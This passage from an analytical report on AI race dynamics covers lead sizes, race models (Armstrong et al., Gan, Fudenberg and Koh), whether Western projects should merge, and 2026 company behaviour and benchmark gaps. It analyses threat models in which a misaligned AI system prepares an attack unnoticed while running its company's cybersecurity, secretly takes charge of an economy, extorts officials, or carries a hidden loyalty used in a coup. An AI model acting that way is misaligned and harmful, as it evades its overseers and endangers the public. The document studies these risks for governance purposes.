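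The leader's human overseers also affect the timings. If a company notices its system preparing an attack and shuts it down, the conflict ends regardless of the lag. But a system that already runs its company's cybersecurity, as Agent-4 does, may be able to prepare without anyone noticing.

### What a two-month lead is worth

The Lag-Attack-Defense model measures a lead in calendar days, and the progress multiplier converts those days into an amount of research progress. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 10 to 25 over the summer of 2027, so its two-month lead over DeepCent grows from 20 to 50 months of algorithmic progress at the speed without AI help. Only the algorithmic half of progress speeds up, so the lead in overall progress grows from about 11 months to about 26.

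DeepCent also has a multiplier, so it wouldn't need 50 months to reach OpenBrain's current position. At a constant multiplier of 10, it would need between two and five months. The gap's growth from 20 months to 50 matters if a system's chance of winning depends on how much stronger it is than its opponent. If that chance depends only on who finishes first, as in the basic Lag-Attack-Defense model, the wider gap matters only insofar as it makes attacks quicker to prepare.

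Converting months to research also assumes that research gets no harder. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) uses an estimate that better software has recently had the same effect as doubling computing power about every six months. At that rate, 20 months of research is worth about 10 times as much computing power, and 50 months about 320 times. If instead the easiest improvements come first and each doubling takes 20% more research than the one before, 20 months is worth about 7 times as much computing power, and 50 months about 40 times. The 20% is only an illustration of how diminishing returns shrink a large lead far more than a small one.

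Limited computing power could lower the multiplier itself. Researchers have to test their ideas with experiments, and thinking faster doesn't give them more chips to run those experiments. If a project spends a tenth of its research time waiting for experiments, and AI systems do everything else instantly, the project becomes at most 10 times faster. For a multiplier of 25, waiting can take up at most 4% of the original time.

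The essay *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes limited computing power as one of two bottlenecks that sceptics expect, the other being the time it takes to build factories and change regulations. In the scenario, smarter researchers compensate by using computing power more efficiently, for instance by choosing better experiments. About half of the scaling of AI since 2020 came from algorithms, which supports the claim that ideas can substitute for chips to some extent. But human researchers found those algorithms while their computing power was also growing quickly, so this does not show that ideas alone could make progress 25 times faster.

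### Leads that last through the economy

A lead could also become permanent without an attack. Sytsma uses the term *decisive economic advantage* for a situation in which an initial lead in AI reinforces itself, so that nothing short of a major shock to the system would let the follower restore the balance in time to matter. Unlike a decisive strategic advantage, which is a position of strength, this is a process in which the gap keeps widening, possibly from a modest start.

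Sytsma models two economies and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it, and in hardware. Wider use generates data and experience, which improve the technology. Better technology makes wider use worthwhile. Meanwhile, ideas spread to the follower and the leader's market fills up, so each gap also tends to close. Leaving out hardware and any temporary head start, the model has two equations:

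- growth of the technology gap = β × deployment gap − a × technology gap
- growth of the deployment gap = ρ × technology gap − b × deployment gap

Here β is how strongly use improves the technology, ρ is how strongly better technology expands use, and *a* and *b* are the rates at which the gaps close by themselves. The technology gap grows if the deployment gap is more than a/β times as large. The deployment gap grows if it is less than ρ/b times as large as the technology gap. Both can happen at once only if a/β is smaller than ρ/b, or in other words if

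β × ρ > a × b

In one of Sytsma's examples, both gaps close at a rate of 0.2 a year, and the reinforcing effects, β and ρ, are both 0.9. The product of the reinforcing effects (0.81) is larger than the product of the closing rates (0.04), so the leader pulls away. In another example, both closing rates are 0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The product of the reinforcing effects (0.005) is then smaller than that of the closing rates (0.0625), so the follower catches up.

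The supply of chips limits how much AI anyone can use. A shortage slows the leader, but its richer economy can buy more chips. Wider use of AI then improves the technology and brings in more income, which pays for still more chips. The follower can't afford to keep up, so the shortage becomes a barrier for it.

Finally, the technology gap may widen even if deployment doesn't contribute, if better AI speeds up AI research. OpenBrain's multiplier comes from this effect, which makes *a* negative in the equations.

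Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values and gave the leader a temporary advantage lasting 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The follower caught up in 20% to 24% of the runs, however long the advantage lasted. A longer head start mainly made the gap bigger. When investment responded quickly to profits, the leader became at least 100 times richer than the follower within 20 years in 46% of runs with a three-month advantage and 62% with a two-year advantage.

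The model is insensitive to the length of the lead because its equations are linear. The rates determine whether the gap grows or shrinks, and the starting gap affects only its later size. The model therefore can't support a claim that, say, a nine-month lead is safe and a twelve-month lead is not.

The percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma sampled. Self-improving AI accounted for 96% of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, and only 82 runs reached that gap without it. Sytsma sampled the effect of self-improvement from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five draws in eight have a self-reinforcing technology gap from the start. The upper limit is based on Eth and Davidson's estimate that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times faster. Sytsma took a fourfold speed-up and assumed that half of software progress matters for the quality of AI across the economy, and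 that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up after ideas spread. Sytsma largely admits that these fractions are guesses.

Self-improvement also limits what a follower can do. Sytsma tested a policy of restricting the leader's chips and slowing its research, starting when the leader was five times richer. The strongest version prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of cases without self-improvement, but only 12% of those with it. Acting earlier helped in the self-improving cases, but the policy still failed about three times in four.

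Sytsma assumes that AI systems work reliably and do what their owners want, so the model includes no loss of control, and the result is one dominant economy rather than one dominant AI system. Where AI improves itself, the leader takes about ten years on average to become 100 times richer, which is slow compared with *AI 2027*. But an AI system that had secretly taken charge of the leading economy could let its advantage grow for years instead of risking an early attack.

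### Why a lead might not last

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether any country could get far enough ahead to dominate the others. Advocates of racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive field, tend to imagine a level of AI that would defeat anything weaker. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a country may need a much larger lead. For example, a country at level 30 could perhaps dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. Military strength also depends on having many weapons, and robotics is advancing slowly enough that better AI may not quickly produce them.

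They give several reasons why a gap that large would be hard to open:

- *Catching up is easier than leading.* If each improvement costs more than the last, the leader pays the most for its progress. Competitors can also train their models on the answers of the leader's model, a technique called *distillation*.
- *States can steal models.* On a widely used scale of five security levels, AI companies are at about level 2 or 3. Only level 5 would protect them from the highest-priority operations of a well-resourced state.
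- *States can sabotage or attack.* A government that expects a competitor to dominate it has a strong incentive to disable the competitor's data centres, by cyberattack or even with missiles.
- *The leader may lose control.* Very fast progress makes it more likely that nobody in the leading country controls its most powerful systems.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not consider these arguments conclusive, and each has a limit. Distillation needs access to the leader's model, which a company can refuse if it keeps its best system for internal research, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. A thief gets one version of a model, flaws included, but not the leader's computing power or its next model. In the same scenario, DeepCent loses ground again after stealing Agent-2. On sabotage, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that cyberattacks have rarely done severe, targeted damage, even in wars between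 states skilled at them. Missiles would be more reliable, but they could start a nuclear war.

In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, theft and distillation reduce the lag. Sabotage lengthens the leader's takeoff, which has the same effect if the follower's takeoff isn't delayed too. Theft, distillation and sabotage can prevent a single winner without eliminating the lead. With the illustrative numbers above, reducing the average lag from 60 days to 30 would lower the leader's chance of winning from 84% to 50%.

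Doubts about whether a lead would last do not settle whether a country should race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the choice as a game between two countries and lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as when neither races. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But a country still gets 1 if both race and 0 if only its opponent does, so racing is never worse than holding back and is sometimes better. They therefore have to rely on their other argument, that restraint and agreements can persuade the opponent not to race.

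A government that has lost control of its AI systems doesn't have a decisive strategic advantage, so the possibility of losing control weakens the case that a lead would let a government dominate the world. But unlike theft or distillation, losing control doesn't bring competitors any closer. The lead may be as long as before, and a misaligned system can now use it.

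## Whether more rivals mean less safety

The Lag-Attack-Defense model assumes that a power-seeking AI system already exists. Whether a developer builds such a system depends partly on how careful the developer is, and careful work takes time. A company with rivals close behind has less time to spare, so many people conclude that fewer projects would be safer. Others reply that a single project would give humanity only one chance to get alignment right.

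### A race in which precautions cost speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the standard model of the worry that more rivals mean less safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability, c, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first system. That system is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

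In the model, only the winning team's precautions matter, because the other teams never finish their systems. There are therefore many projects during development but only one AI system at the end.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. µ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, which makes up for the largest possible difference in skill if µ is 1, but only a tenth of that difference if µ is 10.

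Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, because organisations knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it. However, it also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases that it would have won anyway, where n is the number of teams. The team stops cutting precautions when the gain equals the loss:

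s × e / µ = 1 / n, so **s = µ / (e × n)**

If µ and e are both 1, teams choose a safety level of 0.5 when there are two of them and 0.2 when there are five, so the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Since the formula contains only the product of enmity (e) and the number of teams (n), five teams with an enmity of 0.4 are exactly as dangerous as two teams with an enmity of 1. If µ is at least as large as that product, every team takes full precautions, so an extra team does not increase the danger until the product exceeds µ.

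The size of the lead matters most directly when all the teams know one another's capabilities. The most capable team then always wins, but the second team limits how careful the leader can be. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety level of s, the second team can overtake it only by going below s − Δ, so winning would be worth less than s − Δ to the second team. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e), so the second team doesn't try to overtake as long as s is no more than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses exactly that level, up to a maximum of 1.

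Extra teams make the race more dangerous because they reduce the lead. The average gap between the best two teams is µ/(n + 1), where µ is the range of capability and n is the number of teams, so the gap is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five. A smaller lead allows the leader less safety. At an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.6, and a lead of 0.1 allows only 0.2.

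When each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take the most risk. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of x / (e × (n − 1) + 1), capped at 1. Adding teams lowers safety by making each weak team more reckless, but raises it by making a weak team less likely to win.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following probabilities of disaster at an enmity of 0.5.

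| What the teams know | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 4, two teams | µ = 4, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

More teams usually mean more risk, but they can mean less when skill matters a lot (high µ) and each team knows only its own capability. At µ = 4, five teams are slightly safer than two. At this level of enmity, more teams reduce risk only when µ is above about 3.8, where the risk is already low.

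Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised by the effect of information. Teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a reason to cut corners. Once teams know their own strength, telling them about their rivals lowers the risk in the table when µ is 1 and raises it when µ is 4.

Their advice is to encourage teams to merge, and to reduce enmity by building trust and sharing discoveries. This advice depends on a simple model of a race in which each team chooses its safety level once and can't react to the others. Nobody has measured µ or e for real AI companies, so the model shows which way the risk moves but not how large it is.

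### Slowing down while others race

Companies can change their plans every month, and in newer models they choose how fast to go. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), each AI company decides how much of its computing power to spend on capability research, while safety research gets a fixed 5%. A company that finishes its takeoff earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys every company's business.

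A company in this race slows down by a month only if the delay reduces the total hazard, added up over the takeoff, by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of companies and r is the loss from waiting a month, 0.25% in Gan's example. κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. The first term grows with N because each company causes only 1/N of the hazard and ignores the rest. The second grows because there are more rivals to take the prize from. A month of delay has to remove 5.0% of hazard before any company accepts it when there are two companies, 8.3% when there are three, and 10.6% when there are four.

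| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule sets one speed for all the companies, chosen to maximise their combined value. Gan took the 75% input from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and set κ so that three companies would spend exactly half of their computing power on capability research. If the input is 25% instead, the common rule reduces the risk to 3.8%. The benefit therefore depends heavily on how dangerous a fast takeoff is, which is what people disagree about most.

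The table also assumes that a new company takes over part of the existing hazard. If each company instead adds its own fixed hazard, companies may race less hard as their number grows beyond three, because they split the prize more ways. Total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculated, from one company to five, because a catastrophe could start in more places.

One careful company reduces the risk much less than a rule that all the companies follow. If one of the three nearly stops its capability research, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same restraint would achieve if all three practised it.

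Gan also considers what would happen if every company published its capability findings immediately. No company could get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In Gan's model, close rivals are dangerous because each can still pull away. In practice, companies would publish late and keep some research private. Publishing would also help foreign competitors, which the model leaves out.

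Rivals might also slow down without any rule. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose a speed between zero (pausing) and one (racing) and can change it at any time. Safety research and institutions advance at a fixed speed, g, that is less than one. A disaster that ends both firms' profits is possible only when the more advanced firm is past the level that safety has reached, and it becomes more likely the further the firm gets past it.

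Two firms that are level with each other and with safety can keep racing or advance only as fast as safety does. If racing makes each firm's profits grow by 20% a year and safety advances at half the maximum speed, holding back lowers that growth by ten percentage points. Both firms are then better off holding back if the effective risk of disaster from racing is above 10% a year, but each might still race because it expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the risk is low, and that racing is no longer stable when the risk is high. In between, the firms might settle into either pattern, depending on what each expects the other to do.

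In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms find it harder to hold back if they can hide their progress. A firm whose new capabilities stay invisible until it releases a product can build up a larger lead before its rival responds, so it gains more by cheating. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, teams are safest when they don't know each other's progress, because they choose only once. A team that learns how close its rival is can only respond by taking more risk, whereas firms that choose repeatedly can punish a rival for speeding up. AI companies revise their plans constantly, so Fudenberg and Koh's model fits them better in this respect. But it includes only two firms, and with more firms it would probably be harder to tell which one had sped up.

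In both kinds of model, a lead makes the project in front more cautious but not the projects behind it. In Fudenberg and Koh's cautious pattern, the leading firm pauses at some distance above the safety level, while the firm behind always races to catch up. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find something similar for two states that choose between pausing and racing, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states are nearly level, both race unless they think losing control would be very bad. If one has a clear lead, it may pause while the other keeps racing because it sees a small chance of overtaking. If both fear losing control enough, both pause.

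A long lead makes the world safer only if the leader uses the time well and the pursuer doesn't build something dangerous in the meantime.

### One bad system or one good one

The race models end when one project wins or the takeoff is over. If several projects finish, the world has several powerful AI systems, and simple arithmetic supports opposite conclusions about safety.

Suppose five projects each build a system, and each system has a 90% chance of being aligned regardless of the others. The chance that all five are aligned is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one is misaligned is about 41%, up from 10% with one project. But the chance that at least one is aligned is 99.999%, up from 90%.

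Having four AI projects instead of one makes disaster about four times as likely if one misaligned system is enough to cause it, but almost eliminates the danger if one aligned system is enough to protect people. People who disagree about how many projects there should be may agree on how likely each system is to be misaligned, and disagree only about whether attacking is easier than defending.

Those who fear a single bad system point out that people are fragile and easy to threaten. A system trying to take control might succeed by extorting a few officials, without having to kill everyone. Engineered diseases also seem easier to release than to stop. On this view, an aligned system that arrives three months before a misaligned one doesn't help much unless it can stop other projects from finishing, which would amount to central control of AI.

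Those who hope for a single good system say that, besides fighting, it could help its developer do alignment research, test other companies' systems, or show regulators that a safe method exists. Other companies would then find it hard to claim that safety was impossible. This depends on the developer sharing what it has learned, which may mean giving valuable secrets to its competitors.

One intermediate position is that people are safe whenever most of the systems are aligned. If each of five systems has a 90% chance of being aligned, at least three are aligned 99% of the time, so five are safer than one. If each has only a 10% chance, at least three are aligned less than 1% of the time, so a single system is safer. Under this assumption, adding systems makes the more likely outcome even more likely, whether it is good or bad.

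Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use a thought experiment to argue for having many AI systems. They imagine that each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one system defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that the winner is aligned. If many systems survive, about a tenth of them will almost certainly be aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humanity is safer with these allies, because small states often gain influence by joining coalitions, and people might too.

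The argument depends heavily on the number of systems being large. With only five systems, the chance that none is aligned is 59%, and it takes 22 to bring that chance below 10%. Even then, the aligned tenth must be able to protect people from the rest, who might find it easier to cooperate with one another than with the aligned systems. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also see a danger that AI systems could fight long wars in which people die as bystanders, which a single winner would avoid. They tentatively prefer many systems anyway, provided such wars are rare.

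The thought experiment no longer works if the systems fail together. Suppose all the developers use the same training method, and the method either produces aligned systems or doesn't. Then there is a 10% chance that every system is aligned and a 90% chance that none is, so a thousand systems are no safer than one. The law of large numbers lets us expect about a tenth of the systems to be aligned only if they succeed or fail more or less independently.

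Partial dependence also changes the odds substantially. Suppose the five systems each have a 90% chance of being aligned, and that half the time they all turn out the same way and half the time their outcomes are independent. The chance that none is aligned rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 20, and the chance that all five are aligned rises from 59% to about 75%. Correlation therefore weakens both the argument that more projects add protection and the argument that they add chances of disaster. If developers copy one another's methods and train on similar data, counting companies exaggerates both effects.

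### Whether to merge the Western projects

Governments could change the number of projects directly, as the President does through a merger in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. In Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider whether such a merger would be wise by comparing one project with several on racing, security and the concentration of power.

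A merger would remove the domestic competitors a company has to race against. Hadshar and Davidson think this benefit might be smaller than it looks. Teams inside one project can race each other, and governments can regulate several companies without merging them. Competition can also improve safety, because companies examine one another's systems and want to look responsible to customers.

Competition encourages companies to prevent some dangers more than others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that strong competition will make companies invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, since a safer product is often a better product. But companies neglect research on rare catastrophes, which customers don't notice until it is too late. Loss of control would be one of these catastrophes, so competition for customers may do little to prevent it.

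The effect on a race with China is harder to predict. If the United States pooled its computing power, it could pull further ahead and then afford to slow down at the most dangerous stage. (Going faster early on would, oddly, make it possible to race less later.) Hadshar and Davidson list several things that could go wrong:

- China might merge its own projects, perhaps more efficiently.
- A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive.
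- China might try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan.
- A government that had merged its companies in order to beat China would find it politically difficult to pause, even with a long lead.

The last item challenges the idea that a lead makes a project more cautious. A lead gives a project time to be careful, but the people in charge still have to want to use it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American merger intended to win a race with China could provoke that race.

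It is also uncertain whether a single project would protect its models better against theft. It would have fewer systems to protect and could use the government's best defences. But it would be a more valuable target, so spies would try harder and might start earlier. If it grew very large, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies had between them. Hadshar and Davidson think governments could provide or require strong security for several companies instead. They suspect that a merger would help more against theft by criminals and small states than by China, which has the skill and motive to persist.

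They worry most about concentration of power. A single project would have no Western competitor with the expertise to expose its wrongdoing, or whose competition would force it to sell its best systems. Everyone else would have less access to advanced AI, and the project would work more closely with the government. A small group could more easily hide a secret loyalty in the AI systems and then use them in a coup. Contracts and oversight boards could limit the project's power, but a project that was already very powerful might ignore them, whereas a company can't choose to have no competitors.

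They conclude that it is very unclear whether a merger would be good or bad, but guess that it would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. They think the difference between a well-run and a badly run project, or between well and badly regulated companies, matters more than the number of projects. Their guess also depends on their estimate that the chance of doom from misalignment is less than 10%, and they say that someone with a higher estimate might reasonably favour merging. They are weighing the risk of losing control of AI against the risk of a few people having too much control over it.

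They also don't think a merger is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of projects, but if the market is worth more than twice the cost of training, it can support at least two. Governments could keep a leader from pulling away without shutting down its competitors. For example, they could require the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or to sell competitors the parameters of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best.

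Critics of the note replied that it left out the strongest argument for merging. They argued that each independent project is another chance to build a misaligned system, even if nobody races. Racing makes this worse because hurried projects are more likely to fail and fear of losing leads to more attempts. The critics would rather have one carefully controlled project that examines each system, uses the aligned ones for alignment research, and builds a stronger system only when the odds have improved.

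They made a similar point about theft. Suppose a spy has a 50% chance of stealing a model from one merged project, but a 33% chance with each of three separate companies, because each gets less of the spy's attention. The chance of stealing at least one model from the three companies is then about 70%. The numbers are invented, and the calculation treats every stolen model as equally dangerous, but it shows that dividing a spy's attention among several companies may not be enough to reduce the risk of theft.

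Defenders of having several projects answered that one successful company could save the other companies by solving alignment or by producing convincing evidence that ordinary training leads to power-seeking. The leading critic gave a 75% chance that a shared solution would meaningfully change the risk, but only 30% for the evidence and 20% for good examples of safety policy. He doubted that companies would share so much with competitors. One defender thought that a single good project matters more than a single bad one at present AI capabilities, but that this could reverse once AI systems can design weapons capable of ending civilisation.

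The two sides are closer on regulation than they seem. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that a central body could approve the training of much more capable models while several companies continue to build them, which the critics call centralisation. Such a body could limit the number of risky attempts without giving one project all the power, which would address much of both worries. It would need the knowledge and authority to refuse companies that expect to make billions, and a government that wanted to beat China might not let it refuse them.

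### What companies did in 2026

The events of 2026 allow a rough test of whether companies with close rivals still hold back. In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its main safety commitments. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it no longer promises to do so when it lacks a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). This is very close to the rule in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, where a team takes only as much safety precaution as its lead allows. Because Anthropic wrote the condition into its own policy, the change is also good evidence that at least one company thinks about leads this way.

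OpenAI, by contrast, paused training twice after incidents involving its own AI agents. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios. In September it paused the training of its latest models and said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI had strong competitors at the time, so a close race doesn't always prevent a company from stopping.

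The pauses are weaker evidence that a company would stop before anything had gone wrong. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, an incident raises the risk a firm sees in racing, which makes holding back more attractive whatever its rivals do. A company may also pause because it fears lawsuits, regulators or losing customers. A company gives up little by pausing for two weeks if its nearest rival is months behind, but may give up a lot if the rival is days behind, so judging how much OpenAI gave up would require knowing its lead.

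In the same month, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for everyone to pace the frontier, which means slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools.

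Amodei's position is consistent with the February policy. A company that won't stop alone can still want everyone to stop together, because Gan estimates that one company's restraint achieves about a quarter of the benefit. However, competitors matched only part of the proposal. Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Both companies can keep this commitment to inspection without slowing down.

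Inspection could still help indirectly. If the evaluators quickly reported what they saw, competitors would know sooner when a company was speeding up, which makes cooperation easier to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. This would not work if the evaluators reported only to the company's own board.

Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the established companies and their profits. This concern is reasonable, because companies that agree to slow down together resemble a cartel. In Gan's model, the common rule is by definition the speed that maximises the companies' combined value, and it also cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. An agreement could therefore benefit both the companies and the public. Gan suggests that competition law should distinguish agreements on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. Because his model has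 no prices, it can't measure how much customers would lose by waiting for better AI, or how far a shared pace would protect the leaders from new competitors.

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. In November, Gan still described it as the industry's latest response and predicted that it would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from going faster.

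In Gan's model, the accord can reduce risk if audits make companies do more safety work, but competition removes some of the benefit. When Gan raises safety research from 5% to 25% of computing power at all three companies, the companies also increase capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls from 75% to 54%. Under a common rule with the same amount of safety research, the risk would be 4%. The companies in the model are hypothetical, so these results can't show how the six signatories behaved after September.

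The 2026 record includes no company with a long, secure lead to compare with the others, and no period when only the number of serious competitors changed. Anthropic's policy suggests that small leads discourage companies from promising caution, and OpenAI's pauses suggest that frightening events can make companies cautious anyway. A company pausing without an incident while its closest rival kept going would have been much stronger evidence that competition leaves room for restraint.

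## How far apart the leading developers are, and how concentrated the market is

How much OpenAI gave up by pausing its training depends on how close its nearest rival was. The two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, seem to have been level by November 2026. Their best public models both score about 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), according to a 26 November post in the newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

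Epoch AI's own figures confirm only part of this. Its *Claude Opus 4.5*, an undated page about an older model, lists a best score of 173, which fits the newsletter's number but doesn't show that two companies share first place. In its fuller ranking, *Models*, from early September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 166 points, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 164, and the ten highest-scoring models all came from these two companies.

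### What a two-point gap is worth

To calculate the ECI, Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of the models that have taken it, then gives each model the score that best explains all its results. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) set at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. When Epoch launched the index, five extra points roughly corresponded to a model completing tasks twice as long, as measured by the research organisation METR. If that is still true, a two-point lead means tasks about a third longer.

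Scenario writers measure leads in months, so the points must be converted to time. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the two-point gap between OpenAI and Anthropic in September equals a little over seven weeks. The lead of three to nine months that *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain would be about 3.5 to 10.5 points.

The time a gap in points represents depends on the speed of progress. Models that don't reason step by step before answering have improved by only six points a year, and at that rate the same two points would take four months. The top score rose by seven or eight points between early September and late November, when the usual rate would have added about three. Part of that jump may come from Epoch recalculating its scores, but if the rest is real, each point took less time to gain than before.

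A two-point gap is also well within the margin of error. In June 2026, the news site ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had beaten OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by one point on Epoch's index. GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead by 0.3 points in the scores Epoch published in July, and Fable 5 was ahead by one point again in September. The models had not changed, but Epoch had added results and refitted the index. Epoch's uncertainty ranges for the two models (158 to 169 and 158 to 170) overlap almost completely.

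Two models can also tie because a test has become too easy and both score close to 100%. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, had reached 100% by the time the record stood at 173. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) found that scores on mathematics, science and coding benchmarks meant to last for years came close to the maximum within months.

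A separate index gives a similar result but shares this weakness. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both at 53. GPT-6 Astra completed the tests at about 40% of Claude's cost.

### How long a lead lasts

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, from March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models between then and June 2026. They led for a median of about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

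The leading model changed 17 times, which press reports such as The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* described as the lead changing hands, but the leading company changed much less often. By Epoch's scores, OpenAI held first place from September 2024 to June 2026, apart from two spells of about three weeks when a Google model led. OpenAI's new models often replaced its own earlier ones at the top, as o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro did in turn between April and November 2025.

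The median of seven weeks therefore understates how long a company stays in front. The time another company took to match each OpenAI model is a better measure of its lead, and it can be calculated from Epoch's July scores.

| OpenAI model | Score | First model from another company to match it | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150.0 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.4) | 103 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 154.7 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (155.6) | 56 days |
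| GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) | 157.9 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 (158.3) | 84 days |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 161.3 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (161.0, a near tie) | 47 days |

The waits range from a month and a half to almost three and a half months. (In the September ranking, Opus 4.8 falls just short of GPT-5.4 Pro, which would lengthen the wait for a match to 96 days.) OpenAI's public lead has sometimes reached the low end of the range in *AI 2027* but has not stayed there. GPT-4's lead exceeded the top of the range, but progress was slower then. Epoch AI estimates that the best score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024.

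### The companies behind the top two

The leader's lead over the second company doesn't show how far behind the third is. The next table uses the same July data, which covers models released up to mid-June 2026, and converts each gap into time at 14 points a year.

| Developer | Best score | Points behind OpenAI | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 161.3 | | |
| Anthropic | 161.0 | 0.3 | Less than one |
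| Google | 155.1 | 6.2 | 5 |
| Meta | 154.6 | 6.7 | 6 |
| Alibaba (China) | 153.2 | 8.1 | 7 |
| Z.ai (China) | 152.7 | 8.6 | 7 |
| Moonshot (China) | 151.4 | 9.9 | 8 |
| DeepSeek (China) | 149.7 | 11.6 | 10 |
| xAI | 148.9 | 12.4 | 11 |

The companies behind the top two trail by about as much as *AI 2027* assumed, but that scenario has a single leader, OpenBrain. Seven other companies are within about six points of one another. Veld's scenario, with American companies a month apart and China more than six months behind, fits better, although its third American company is much closer to the leaders than Google or Meta was in June.

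By other measures, the top tier includes more companies. In the Arena ranking, people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and each company gets an Elo rating like a chess player's. In March 2026, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another, according to Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026). A 22-point gap means that people would prefer the higher-rated company's answer about 53% of the time. DeepSeek was 79 points behind Anthropic, so people would prefer Anthropic's answer about 61% of the time.

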